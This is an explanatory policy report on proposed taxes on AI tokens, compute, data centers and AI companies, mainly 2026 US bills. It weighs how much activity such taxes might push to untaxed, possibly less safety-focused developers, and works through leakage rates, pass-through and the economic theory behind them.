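# Can AI compute or inference be taxed without shifting development to less safe developers?

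## How a tax on AI could help less safe developers

A tax on artificial intelligence (AI) is a charge on the computing power, electricity, sales or profit involved in building AI systems or selling their use. Several members of the US Congress proposed such taxes in 2026, many of them to fund help for workers who lose jobs to automation. Critics reply that AI development would move beyond the tax's reach. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a tax on computing power would not change the global pace of AI and would only send investment elsewhere.

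A second worry is safety. Powerful models can help people mount cyberattacks or build weapons, and developers differ in how hard they work to prevent this. A tax that fell mainly on careful developers might shift customers to less careful ones. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

### What there is to tax

Developers train a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both take compute, the computing power of specialised chips, which operators house by the thousand in data centers. The distinction between training and inference matters less than it did because developers now widely use extra compute during inference, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This can make a model more capable, so a tax on inference is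 partly a tax on capability.

Sellers usually measure AI use in tokens. The *Models & Pricing* page of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, defines a token as the smallest unit of text the model recognises, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. DeepSeek bills for both input and output tokens. On the price page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the strongest models on sale, a million input tokens cost $8 and a million output tokens cost $40.

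Before a user can buy those tokens, a chip maker sells chips to a data center operator, which rents computing time to a model developer. Some companies do several of these jobs. A government can tax any of these steps.

| Who pays first | What the government charges | What the tax reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of chips | A share of the chip's price | New computing capacity, whatever its use |
| Data center operator | A sum per kilowatt-hour of electricity | Training, inference and ordinary computing |
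| Buyer of computing time | A share of the rental bill | Training and inference on rented machines |
| Seller of model access | Tokens sold, or the revenue from them | Inference that customers pay for |
| Company | Profit above a normal return | Earnings from any stage |

Faivre and Cen (2026) stress in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a token tax falls on the use of models but misses most of the training that produces them. An electricity tax covers both, though it also covers computing unrelated to AI. One bill in Congress, described by Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $8.8 million a year for a data center drawing a steady 100 megawatts.

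### Four ways to set the charge, and who bears it

Suppose a government charges a per-unit tax of $1 per million output tokens and sellers add all of it to their prices. The price of Fable 5.2 rises from $40 to $41, an increase of 2.5%. The price of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which Fortune (2026) reported at $1.32 in peak hours, rises to $2.32, an increase of 76%. Before a price increase in August 2026, V4-Flash cost $0.28, and the same tax would have more than quadrupled its price.

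A percentage tax takes a share of the price instead. At 10% it adds $4 to Fable 5.2 and 13 cents to V4-Flash, and Fable 5.2 still costs about thirty times as much. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax of this kind, charged on inference at the point of sale. Tokens are also an awkward unit for a fixed tax because developers split text into them differently. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) relays a point from David Friedman, a critic of token taxes, that the same content can take two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English.

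A fixed charge on every seller would favor expensive models, many of them American, over cheap ones, many of them Chinese. If the government could collect only from American sellers, the tax would favor the Chinese models instead, so its effect depends on where it applies.

Governments charge an origin-based tax where the service is produced and a destination-based tax where the customer is. If a firm in Ohio buys $1,000 of inference from an American developer whose machines in Brazil answer the requests, a 10% origin-based US tax raises nothing, because the computing happened in Brazil. A 10% destination-based US tax raises $100. If the machines are in Ohio and the customer is in Brazil, the origin-based tax raises $100 and the destination-based tax raises nothing.

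Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax tokens where users are billed, partly so that developers gain nothing by running models in low-tax countries. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulated moving AI compute in steps from home to mostly offshore. Revenue from a levy on AI value recognised at home did not change, and only a tax base tied to the servers' location would have shrunk. This result is close to true by definition, so it clarifies the logic more than it measures an effect. The simulation does support the critics in one case, a US token tax on the companies that provide the models. That tax would depend on where the seller is based, so a Chinese company selling to the Ohio firm would owe nothing.

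The company that sends a tax to the government may not be the one that bears it. Pass-through is the share of a tax that reaches customers as a higher price. If a $4 tax raises the price of a million tokens from $40 to $43, pass-through is 75% and the developer absorbs the remaining $1. High pass-through gives customers a reason to switch to another developer, while low pass-through gives them little reason to switch but shrinks the developer's budget, which carries other risks.

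### Measuring what moves

Economists who study carbon prices have a measure for activity that escapes a tax, and it carries over to AI without much change:

$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{\text{rise in untaxed activity}}{\text{fall in taxed activity}}$$

Suppose that without a tax, one group of developers would sell 1,000 trillion tokens a month and all others would sell 300 trillion. With a tax on the first group, it sells 800 trillion and the others sell 350 trillion. The leakage rate is the untaxed developers' gain divided by the taxed developers' loss, which is 50 divided by 200, or 25%. Total sales fall by 150 trillion. At a leakage rate of 100%, the tax would shift sales to untaxed developers without reducing the total. ITIF's claim amounts to a leakage rate of about 100%, but ITIF gives no estimate to support it.

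To calculate leakage, the changes in taxed and untaxed sales both have to be measured against what would have happened without the tax, which is hard to know in a market growing this fast. Taxed sales could double and still be lower than they would have been without the tax. The result also depends on the unit. If a customer replaces a million Fable 5.2 output tokens with a million from V4-Flash, leakage is 100% in tokens but about 3% in revenue.

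Faivre and Cen use the word more broadly, to include companies that report their profits in a low-tax country. That costs the treasury money but does not change who builds the models or how.

### A less safe developer is not the same as a less safe country

Here, a less safe developer is one that does less than others to test, safeguard or secure models of similar capability, or to disclose their dangers. Capability has to be similar because a weak model with no safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong one with good safeguards.

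The definition of a less safe developer is about firms, but the critics mostly talk about countries. A company that moves its computing abroad can keep its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable 5.2 with safeguards that send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and it could apply the same safeguards if it ran the model in Mexico. A tax can also help a less careful developer without anything crossing a border. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold, and some customers would presumably move to those smaller firms, regardless of how well the firms test their models.

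Even when a tax moves customers to a foreign supplier, that supplier may not be less safe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case against AI regulation, describes the idea that Chinese AI development is a "wild west" as largely a myth. Judging which developers take less care, and by how much, requires looking at their safety records.

### Four routes to a worse outcome

Critics most often say a tax could help less safe developers by causing AI work to relocate. ITIF names Brazil and Mexico as the newest hotspots for data center investment and notes the ambitions of the United Arab Emirates, though it attributes current interest in foreign sites to political resistance at home, not to a tax. Developers already price by location. Anthropic charges 1.1 times its normal rate to customers who require inference to run in the United States, which suggests that other requests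 may run elsewhere.

Relocation affects safety mainly through the security of model weights, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. A site abroad might be easier to break into or more exposed to pressure from the host government. IFP (2025), a think tank, told the US government that the AI industry already underinvests in protecting its technology against hostile states. This is a real risk, but relocation doesn't give rivals more customers or change the developer's testing and safeguards.

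A rival does gain ground when customers switch suppliers. Friedman argues that a tax on American providers would act as a subsidy for foreign inference, because American companies would send their requests abroad. The defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey made the same complaint. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at $10 per million output tokens. A 10% tax, fully passed on to customers, would raise the price of Fable 5.2 from four times that to 4.4 times. Customers who already pay four times as much have some reason to, and it isn't clear how many would switch over another 10%.

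Some customers could avoid a tax on token sales by self-hosting, which means running a model on their own or rented machines instead of buying tokens from a seller. Moonshot publishes the weights of its K3 models, so anyone with the hardware can run them. Chinese developers are now the global default for such open-weight models, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Irwin and colleagues list self-hosting as an unsolved problem for their own proposal.

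A tax on AI compute can shift chips to untaxed developers even if no customers switch to them. Suppose factories can make 100,000 AI chips in a quarter, and taxed companies buy 80,000 of them. The tax makes some of those companies' projects unprofitable, so they now want only 70,000 at the old price. If the factories keep producing at capacity, the price drops until someone buys the other 10,000. If untaxed buyers take them all, leakage is 100%. If the factories instead cut output by 6,000 and untaxed buyers take the other 4,000, leakage is 40%. Supply was tight in 2026. Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits* describes chip shortages and data center bottlenecks that held back capacity while OpenAI and Anthropic restricted heavy users. In a shortage, the price may barely need to fall because other buyers are already waiting. Those buyers could be careful or careless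 about safety, and export controls prevent some potential buyers from getting the chips.

A tax could also make development less safe without moving it. A taxed developer that cannot raise its prices may be tempted to cut safety work, since much of the benefit of that work goes to people outside the company. IFP describes American developers as locked in a race with one another and calls the resulting neglect of security a market failure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a formal model of such a race, in which safe developers pay a cost *c* that unsafe ones avoid while moving faster. A tax *t* owed only by the safe developers would raise their disadvantage from *c* to *c + t*, while a tax owed by all developers would leave it at *c*.

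A tax can also favor safer developers. Faivre and Cen suggest charging lower rates to companies that meet safety benchmarks and spending the revenue on public oversight of AI. They acknowledge that the benchmarks would have to be hard to game.

### The argument as a chain

Laid out in full, the fear needs four premises:

1. The tax raises the cost of AI work for the firms that owe it.
2. Some of that work moves to untaxed firms or places instead of disappearing.
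3. The work that moves ends up with less safe developers.
4. The danger added there exceeds the danger removed at the taxed firms.

Whether a tax on AI raises developers' costs depends on the kind of tax. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on true windfall profits leaves the underlying investment intact, though they doubt that governments can easily capture such profits. Taxes on tokens, compute and electricity do raise costs.

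OpenAI has used an argument like the second premise to oppose regulation, warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* replies partly that rules slow developers down much less than the developers claim. That reply doesn't work well for taxes, because the law sets the size of a tax. How firms and customers would respond to a tax is still an open question, and some will do less AI work overall rather than move it elsewhere.

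Critics of AI taxes rarely argue for the third premise. ITIF worries about American leadership. Leddy quotes Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who lists jobs, the tax base and geopolitical influence in writing about blocking data centers. Those concerns would be just as strong if every foreign developer were careful. Relocation alone does not satisfy the premise, because the developer stays the same. Switching and freed chips satisfy it only if the firms that gain are less careful. If a tax shrinks safety budgets, the argument needs neither this premise nor the one before it, because the taxed firms themselves become less safe.

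The fourth premise depends on how much activity leaks, how much riskier it is with its new developer, and what kind of activity it is. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a tax on use falls on everyday, mostly harmless work and misses the training of more dangerous systems. If so, the work that leaks is mostly harmless too, and moving a task like summarizing a spreadsheet to Moonshot makes the task itself no more dangerous. But sales of inference help pay for the next training run, so a customer who switches helps fund a different developer's next model. If customers host the model themselves, its developer may earn nothing from their use, but it also cannot monitor that use for misuse. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

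## The taxes that have been proposed, and who would escape them

Nearly every detailed plan comes from the United States, where Democrats and one independent in Congress proposed several between June and September 2026. Congress has passed none of them. The investor Mark Cuban and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have suggested their own taxes, without accompanying bills. The column on where each tax applies matters most for relocation and has the most gaps.

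| Proposal and status | What it taxes | Rate | Who pays | Where it applies | Who or what is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044 (House bill, August 2026) | Value of tokens, or revenue from AI services | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, whichever is more; rises with unemployment | Large AI companies | Unclear from summaries | Some research and nonprofit use; open-weight models, unless a company deploys them to cut workforce costs |
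| Sen. Ron Wyden's data center tax (white paper, August 2026) | Gross receipts of data centers | "Low single-digit" percentage | Data center operators | Data centers in the US; foreign ones undecided | Internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments, small local operators, most equipment from before 2024 |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas's Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, H.R. 10102 (House bill, August 2026) | Electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centers | Data centers in the US | Sites of 1 megawatt or less |
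| Sen. Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act (Senate bill, September 2026) | AI "computational processing", digital advertising revenue, excess profits | For processing, a sum per 10 kilobytes | The largest technology companies | Unclear from coverage | Smaller companies |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S. 4825 (Senate bill, June 2026) | Ownership of AI companies | Enough new stock to give the government 50% | Companies with over $200 million in yearly AI receipts | Any corporation or partnership | Companies below the threshold |
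| Mark Cuban's token tax (suggestion, May 2026) | Tokens | Under 50 cents per million | Commercial AI providers | Unspecified | Open-source models; models running on personal devices |
| Dario Amodei's revenue tax (suggestion) | Revenue from model use | 3% | AI companies | Unspecified | None specified |

### Tokens and revenue

Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced his bill on August 6. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), shows that it was referred to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. The tax revenue would create jobs in fields such as child care and housing construction.

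According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, a company would owe the larger of two sums each year. One is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens its models process. The other is 3% of what customers pay for its AI services, plus some dealings with affiliated companies. A company that sells every token at the market price would owe the 3%, because both sums would be based on the same figure. The token sum is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen at a company that gives much of its service away. A developer with $10 billion in revenue and $20 billion worth of tokens would owe $400 million on the tokens instead of $300 million on the revenue.

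Accounts differ on which tokens would be taxed. PRIA refers to tokens processed, Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) to input tokens, and the press release from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), to tokens sold. A tax on tokens sold would not cover inference a developer runs for its own purposes.

The starting rates are low. At 3%, a million output tokens from Fable 5.2 would cost about $1.20 more than today's $40 if Anthropic passed on the whole tax. The rates rise once U-4, an unemployment measure that also counts people who have given up looking for work, exceeds 5%. So the tax would be heaviest if AI had already displaced many workers. By then companies would presumably be spending far more on AI and have more to gain from an untaxed supplier, so the starting rates are a poor guide to how much activity the tax might eventually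 push away. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

The proposal treats open-weight models separately, taxing the company that deploys one, and only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A firm that replaced its call center staff with Moonshot's Kimi would owe the tax, while a firm that built a new product on Kimi would not. Applying this rule would require establishing why a firm deployed a model, and a firm that stops hiring could be hard to classify. PRIA's summary also gives no rule for foreign sellers. The important case is an American company that buys tokens directly from a developer in China. Whether that sale would be taxed depends on how the Treasury defines a covered company and whether it can collect.

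Casar (2026) had earlier proposed a broader base in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, measuring tokens together with the computing power used to train and run models so that companies couldn't game the token count. He would also have charged more for AI used by big corporations than for AI used by individuals. The August bill uses revenue instead of computing power as its second measure, so it doesn't directly count the computing used for training.

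Amodei's suggestion is close to the revenue half of Casar's tax. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he called a 3% tax on revenue from model use a "reasonable solution to the problem", though against his economic interest. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10% on its token use. Their willingness is weak evidence that such taxes do no competitive harm, since their American rivals would owe the same tax.

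Cuban instead wants a fixed tax per token, partly to push companies to use less electricity, and expects it to raise about $10 billion a year at first, according to Digital Today. At the full 50 cents per million tokens, that would take 20 quadrillion tokens a year. A fixed tax raises the price of cheap models by the largest percentage, and this one would add up to 38% to the peak price of DeepSeek's V4-Flash. But Cuban would exempt open-source models, which include many of the cheap ones. An American company selling access to Kimi would apparently owe nothing, while Anthropic would have to pay.

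Palmer Luckey, who objected that the tax would make foreign models more attractive, also objected that the government would build a system for tracking all AI use and punish people who don't report theirs. This is an argument against closing the gaps, since taxing self-hosted or foreign models would require more tracking than taxing a few large sellers.

Tom Steyer, campaigning for governor of California, proposed a vaguer tax of "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data that large AI companies process, without specifying the fraction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If the unit is a token, a hundredth of a cent would come to $100 per million tokens, two and a half times the price of Fable 5.2's output, while matching Cuban's 50 cents would take a twenty-thousandth of a cent. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the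 American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that governments can define a token. Irwin and colleagues would have auditors check token counts, which would help with false reporting but would still let developers define the unit.

### Data centers and electricity

Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has the most carefully worked-out plan for data centers, although it isn't yet a bill. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, by the committee's Democratic staff, invited comments until August 31 and promised draft language in the fall. The plan would first remove tax breaks, including bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it. It would then impose a new tax on the gross receipts of data centers in the United States.

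A tax on data center receipts would miss a company that runs its own AI service in its own data center, because the company doesn't bill itself for computing. A rival that rents computing time would pay the tax indirectly, through the data center's owner. The staff propose a deemed minimum for the largest companies. The government would add up part of the cost of buildings and equipment, the yearly cost of rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup typical of the technology industry. The company would pay tax on that total or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater.

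Suppose the counted costs come to $10 billion a year, the markup is 20% and the tax rate is 2%. The deemed receipts are $12 billion and the tax is $240 million. If the same data center sold only $3 billion of computing to outsiders, a plain receipts tax would raise $60 million. (The staff have set neither the markup nor the rate.)

The staff suggest, as an example, that the minimum might apply to operators with more than $25 billion in data center assets. It could also apply to a data center that does more than half its work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services, which would cover a technology company that leases a whole site to avoid owning it. A mid-sized developer with $10 billion of its own data centers, all serving its own models, would apparently meet neither test and owe very little.

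Older equipment also lowers a data center's tax, except at the largest companies. If $1 million of a data center's assets date from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax falls by 20%.

The largest gap is foreign data centers, which would escape the tax even when serving American customers because the tax is origin-based. The staff write only that the treatment of such sites merits "further consideration". By contrast, any data center in orbit that serves American customers would owe the tax, and if its owner claimed that it was a foreign asset, the government would withhold tax from American customers' payments. Applying the same withholding to payments for data center services in Canada or Brazil would close much of the gap. It might not cover Americans who buy finished answers from a foreign AI company, since they aren't obviously buying data center services.

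Salinas's electricity tax is simpler and has no such provision. Leddy reports that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which at one cent per kilowatt-hour implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, or a steady draw of about 20 gigawatts. The tax would cover training, internal use and open-weight models equally, provided the machines are in the United States. A state tax, such as Virginia's on data center electricity, is easier to escape, because an operator can build in another state.

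Senator Mark Warner's bill, S. 5054, would end bonus depreciation for data centers that do at least 20% of their work on AI, unless their buildings earn a high environmental rating. It contains no new tax. The change would raise costs for new American sites, but a company could avoid this by building abroad or earning the rating.

### Kilobytes and stock

Kelly's bill has three taxes, and the one on AI use has the strangest base. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that it taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes it as a tax on the data that AI generates.

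A ten-kilobyte unit holds about 10,000 characters of plain English text, or several pages. A two-megabyte picture is 200 units. If the count covers only finished output, a three-page proof that took a model hours to produce would be taxed less than a cartoon. The tax would then depend on neither the computing used nor the price paid. Like Cuban's charge, it would weigh most on cheap models.

Kelly's tax on excess profits might discourage investment less, if the government can measure those profits. Kelly's office did not answer Roll Call's question about how much the taxes would raise.

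Sanders has proposed a tax that companies would pay in stock. Roll Call and Osmonbekov both describe a one-time levy, and Osmonbekov names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the companies that would pay it. But the bill's text, in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million in receipts from AI services, AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, which would include chip makers and data center operators. Whenever a company later issues stock, it must also issue an equal amount to the government.

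The second provision makes it expensive to fund growth by selling shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion after the levy, half of it privately owned, sells new shares for $1 billion and builds a data center worth $1.5 billion. The company is now worth $101.5 billion, and private investors still own half, or $50.75 billion. The new investors' shares are worth the $1 billion they paid, so the old private owners have $49.75 billion, down from $50 billion. The data center would have to be worth $2 billion for them to break even. Borrowing avoids the problem because a loan creates no new shares. But AI developers raise a great deal of money by selling stock, so the provision would be a strong reason to found new AI companies abroad.

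Sanders's plan defines a covered company without a nationality test, but it is hard to see how the Treasury would make a company in Beijing issue it shares. Unlike the other proposals, the plan would have a seven-member commission vote the government's stock to promote a list of goals that includes public safety, even where those goals conflict with the financial interests of other owners. With half the votes, the commissioners could do more for safety at a company than any tax rate, if they voted that way.

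### Outside Washington

Hardly any proposals outside the United States have been worked out in detail. Pasquale Tridico, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said in 2024 that AI should be taxed across Europe but admitted that he didn't know how, according to Bloomberg Government. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors low and neutral taxes, would rather have countries extend their value-added taxes to digital services they don't yet cover. About 170 countries have a value-added tax, but the United States does not, and a new consumption tax there would be unpopular. So for now, an American tax on AI would probably be one that other countries don't have, which is when leakage is most likely.

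Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, wants a token tax on commercial AI to pay for apprenticeships, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. ALEC, a conservative group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers, has a model bill called *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* that would forbid taxes that single out computing power, AI development or AI deployment. A state that adopted it would be a natural place for AI developers to go to avoid taxes in neighboring states.

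### After the November elections

Democratic gains in the November 2026 elections improve the chances of a hearing more than the chances of a law. These bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, which gives Casar and Salinas a procedural advantage over Kelly and Sanders. But any tax needs either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, so it needs Republican support. The Republicans Osmonbekov mentions have backed better tracking of AI layoffs and a credit for retraining workers, but none has backed a tax on AI.

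Democrats would also have to agree among themselves. When Roll Call wrote about Kelly's bill in September, the party had no common position, and neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a cosponsor. Casar's had three by August 20. Public opinion may help the Democrats. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, cites a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Pollsters seldom ask people to weigh such taxes against losing investment to another country.

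### The argument over competitiveness

Critics mainly argue that an American tax would send investment abroad. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, written for the Tax Foundation, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson argue that both the Wyden and Warner plans could drive data center construction overseas, along with other AI investment, because neither plan applies to data centers outside the United States. ITIF makes the same argument against taxing compute.

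Lautz and colleagues have a good point about Wyden's tax base. A tax on gross receipts ignores costs, so its weight depends on the profit margin:

$$\text{share of profit taken} = \frac{\text{tax rate on receipts}}{\text{profit margin}}$$

A 4% tax takes 40% of the profit of an operator with a 10% margin, and 200% of the profit of one with a 2% margin. A "low single-digit" rate could therefore determine where a thin-margin operator builds. The very large companies that Wyden has in mind may have much higher margins, and at a 40% margin the same tax takes 10% of profit.

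Lautz and colleagues' estimates for Warner's bill give less support to their warning about relocation. Using the Tax Foundation's model of the US economy, they estimate that ending bonus depreciation for AI data centers would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after allowing for a slightly smaller economy. Most of that is tax that companies would otherwise pay later, and the yearly revenue turns negative by 2034. In the long run, the economy would be less than 0.05% smaller. Data centers are a small part of the economy, so the effect on them could still be large. But they don't estimate how much construction would move, and their claim that some would move does not come from the model.

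Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that commerce would pick up overseas if data centers were blocked, but he would end subsidies for them. He predicts that "these data centers will be built without all the subsidies" because demand is so strong. If he is right, companies earn enough from American sites to absorb a modest increase in cost, which is close to what Wyden's staff believe. Lincicome's view could be consistent with the Tax Foundation's if bonus depreciation is a normal feature of a sound tax code, as the Tax Foundation holds, and not a subsidy. But a builder comparing Virginia with Brazil would care about the cost, whatever the tax break is called.

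The Tax Foundation would instead let companies deduct their investment and then tax the profits. Gordon and Patel, at Brookings, would also rather reform the taxation of capital generally than single out AI. A profit tax does little to raise the cost of a token, so it gives customers little reason to switch developers. But Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Casar wants a tax that raises money even if employers lay people off before AI companies make a profit. The drawback is that it would tax companies while they are still losing money.

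Casar has responded to the objection about China. He writes that he is "not interested in a race to the bottom" in which Chinese and American workers both lose and only the very wealthy win. He calls slower adoption of AI by big companies "a feature as much as a bug", since it would give workers time to adapt. He is defending the purpose of the tax. He doesn't dispute that American developers might lose business to Chinese ones, or address the concern that those rivals test their models less.

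Wyden's staff dispute the prediction. They write that their plan would not endanger America's global lead in AI, noting that data center construction has quadrupled in four years and that the largest companies were on course to spend about $700 billion in 2026. They want any rule on avoidance abroad to take account of the US lead in advanced data centers and of "non-tax barriers" that would keep companies at home anyway. They don't name the barriers, but likely ones include export controls on advanced chips and the time it takes to find power and land in a new country.

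Some of the American lead is in power lines, fiber cables and finished buildings, which can't easily be moved, and a small tax won't make anyone abandon them. Some of it is the skill of companies like Microsoft and Amazon at designing and running data centers, which they can use in another country. The staff's argument is therefore stronger for existing data centers than for those that companies have yet to place, and most of Wyden's tax would fall on new ones.

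## What economic theory predicts

Wyden's staff and their critics disagree about how many data centers a tax would drive abroad. Economists have an older objection to taxing computing, which would apply even if no data centers moved. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, governments should tax final consumption rather than the inputs firms use in production.

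### Consumption and inputs

Suppose an insurer uses AI to process a batch of claims because the tokens cost $100, while older software and staff time would cost $105. A 10% tax on tokens raises the cost of AI to $110, so the insurer returns to the older method. Processing the claims now uses $5 more of the economy's resources, and the government collects nothing from the tax. A tax on insurance policies would be the same whichever method the insurer used, so the insurer would keep using AI and the government would still raise money.

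Consumption taxes also do harm, since people buy less and may work less. Diamond and Mirrlees argue that a government free to set those taxes gains nothing by also making firms produce less efficiently. The same reasoning applies to where firms produce. An origin-based tax on computing can make it more profitable to run a job in Brazil even if the job would use fewer resources in Ohio. A destination-based tax avoids this.

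The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that firms are competitive and take prices as given, and that production harms no third parties. It also assumes that the government can tax each good and each kind of labor at a separate rate, and can tax away pure profit, meaning profit above what investors need in order to invest. Most of these assumptions fit AI poorly. A few developers lead the market, Gordon and Patel doubt that governments can capture windfall profits, and a model can hurt people who never bought access to it. Anyone who proposes a compute tax therefore has to explain which assumption fails and why the tax is the right remedy.

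Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, apply the distinction to AI. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis.) They divide AI's effect on the economy into two stages. In the first, AI gradually displaces workers, but people still consume what the economy produces. Taxes on labor supply about three quarters of US federal tax revenue, so as labor income shrinks, consumption taxes have to raise more. Korinek and Lockwood would accept taxes on digital services, AI tokens and robot services, as long as the final buyer pays. They would reject taxes on owning robots or on computing power, and they liken a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

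Under Korinek and Lockwood's rule, a consumer would pay tax on a chatbot subscription, while an insurer would pay nothing on the tokens it buys. This tax is much narrower than Casar's, whose summaries mention no general exemption for business customers. It should also shift less demand to untaxed developers. A business that owes no tax has no tax reason to switch to Kimi, and a consumer would owe the same percentage on Kimi as on Fable 5.2, provided the government could collect from both sellers. Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on computation. In Korinek and Lockwood's view, the risk from a token tax is low only if business customers are exempt.

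*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes a hypothetical second stage in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest most of the surplus in data centers and power plants. Such companies pay few wages, report little profit and sell little to human consumers, so the taxes that worked in the first stage collect almost nothing. Governments might then have to tax the resources that AI systems accumulate. The paper treats this as a harvesting problem. Taxing less now leaves more to tax later, just as a forester who cuts less timber this year has a bigger forest next year. The best tax rate on autonomous AI therefore depends on how strongly people prefer consumption now to consumption later.

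The argument for not taxing compute in the first stage is that a tax would slow growth. If fast development is itself dangerous, slowing it has a benefit that this argument leaves out.

### Models that favor a tax on AI

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, get a different answer by dropping the assumption that a government can tax each kind of labor separately. In their model, the government wants to move income between cognitive and manual workers, from the better-paid group to the other, but it sees only what people earn, not which kind of worker they are. If it taxes the better-paid group too heavily, those workers gain by earning less and collecting the transfers themselves. That incentive depends on the gap between the two wages, and in this model more AI lowers cognitive wages relative to manual ones.

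As long as cognitive workers earn more than manual workers, extra AI narrows the gap between them and makes redistribution easier. The best policy is then to subsidize AI and tax traditional capital such as machines and buildings. Once AI has pushed cognitive pay so low that manual workers are better off, extra AI widens the gap, and the best policy becomes taxing AI and subsidizing traditional capital. Growiec and colleagues place the turning point at the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, and they think it could come soon. A universal basic income would not change the result.

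*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) separates AI software from hardware such as compute and robots. If chips count as traditional capital, the later policy would tax the use of AI software and subsidize chips, which is closer to a token tax than a compute tax.

Falk and Tsoukalas, whose argument Faivre and Cen summarize, drop the assumption that production harms no outsiders. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves the whole wage, but the worker's lost spending also hurts other firms. Each firm therefore automates more than it would if all the firms decided together. Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax, which charges a decision-maker for the harm done to others. A company couldn't easily avoid a tax on automation itself by switching AI suppliers, since it would owe as much for replacing its call center with Kimi as with Fable 5.2. It could still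 avoid the tax by moving the call center abroad.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a government can support displaced workers through ordinary taxes and benefits. If it can, a tax on AI only adds waste; otherwise, the AI tax serves a purpose that no other tax does. This doesn't settle the safety question. The model by Growiec and colleagues has no foreign AI suppliers or AI disasters, so it can't show whether a tax would shift AI activity abroad or whether a smaller AI industry would be safer.

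### How much leakage cancels the gain

Suppose a tax reduces the AI work of taxed firms by an amount *A*, and a share *L* of that work reappears with untaxed firms. Each unit of work carries a risk *r* at the taxed firms and *R* at the untaxed ones. The taxed firms' risk falls by *rA*, and the untaxed firms' risk rises by *RLA*:

$$\text{change in risk} = RLA - rA = A(RL - r)$$

Total risk falls only if

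$$L < \frac{r}{R}$$

In the earlier example, taxed developers lose 200 trillion tokens a month and the others gain 50 trillion, a leakage rate of 25%. If the untaxed developers are three times as risky per token, the break-even rate is one third, so the tax still reduces total risk. If a trillion tokens from a taxed developer carry one unit of risk, the tax removes 200 units and adds 150. If the others gained 80 trillion tokens instead, a leakage rate of 40%, they would add 240 units and total risk would rise by 40.

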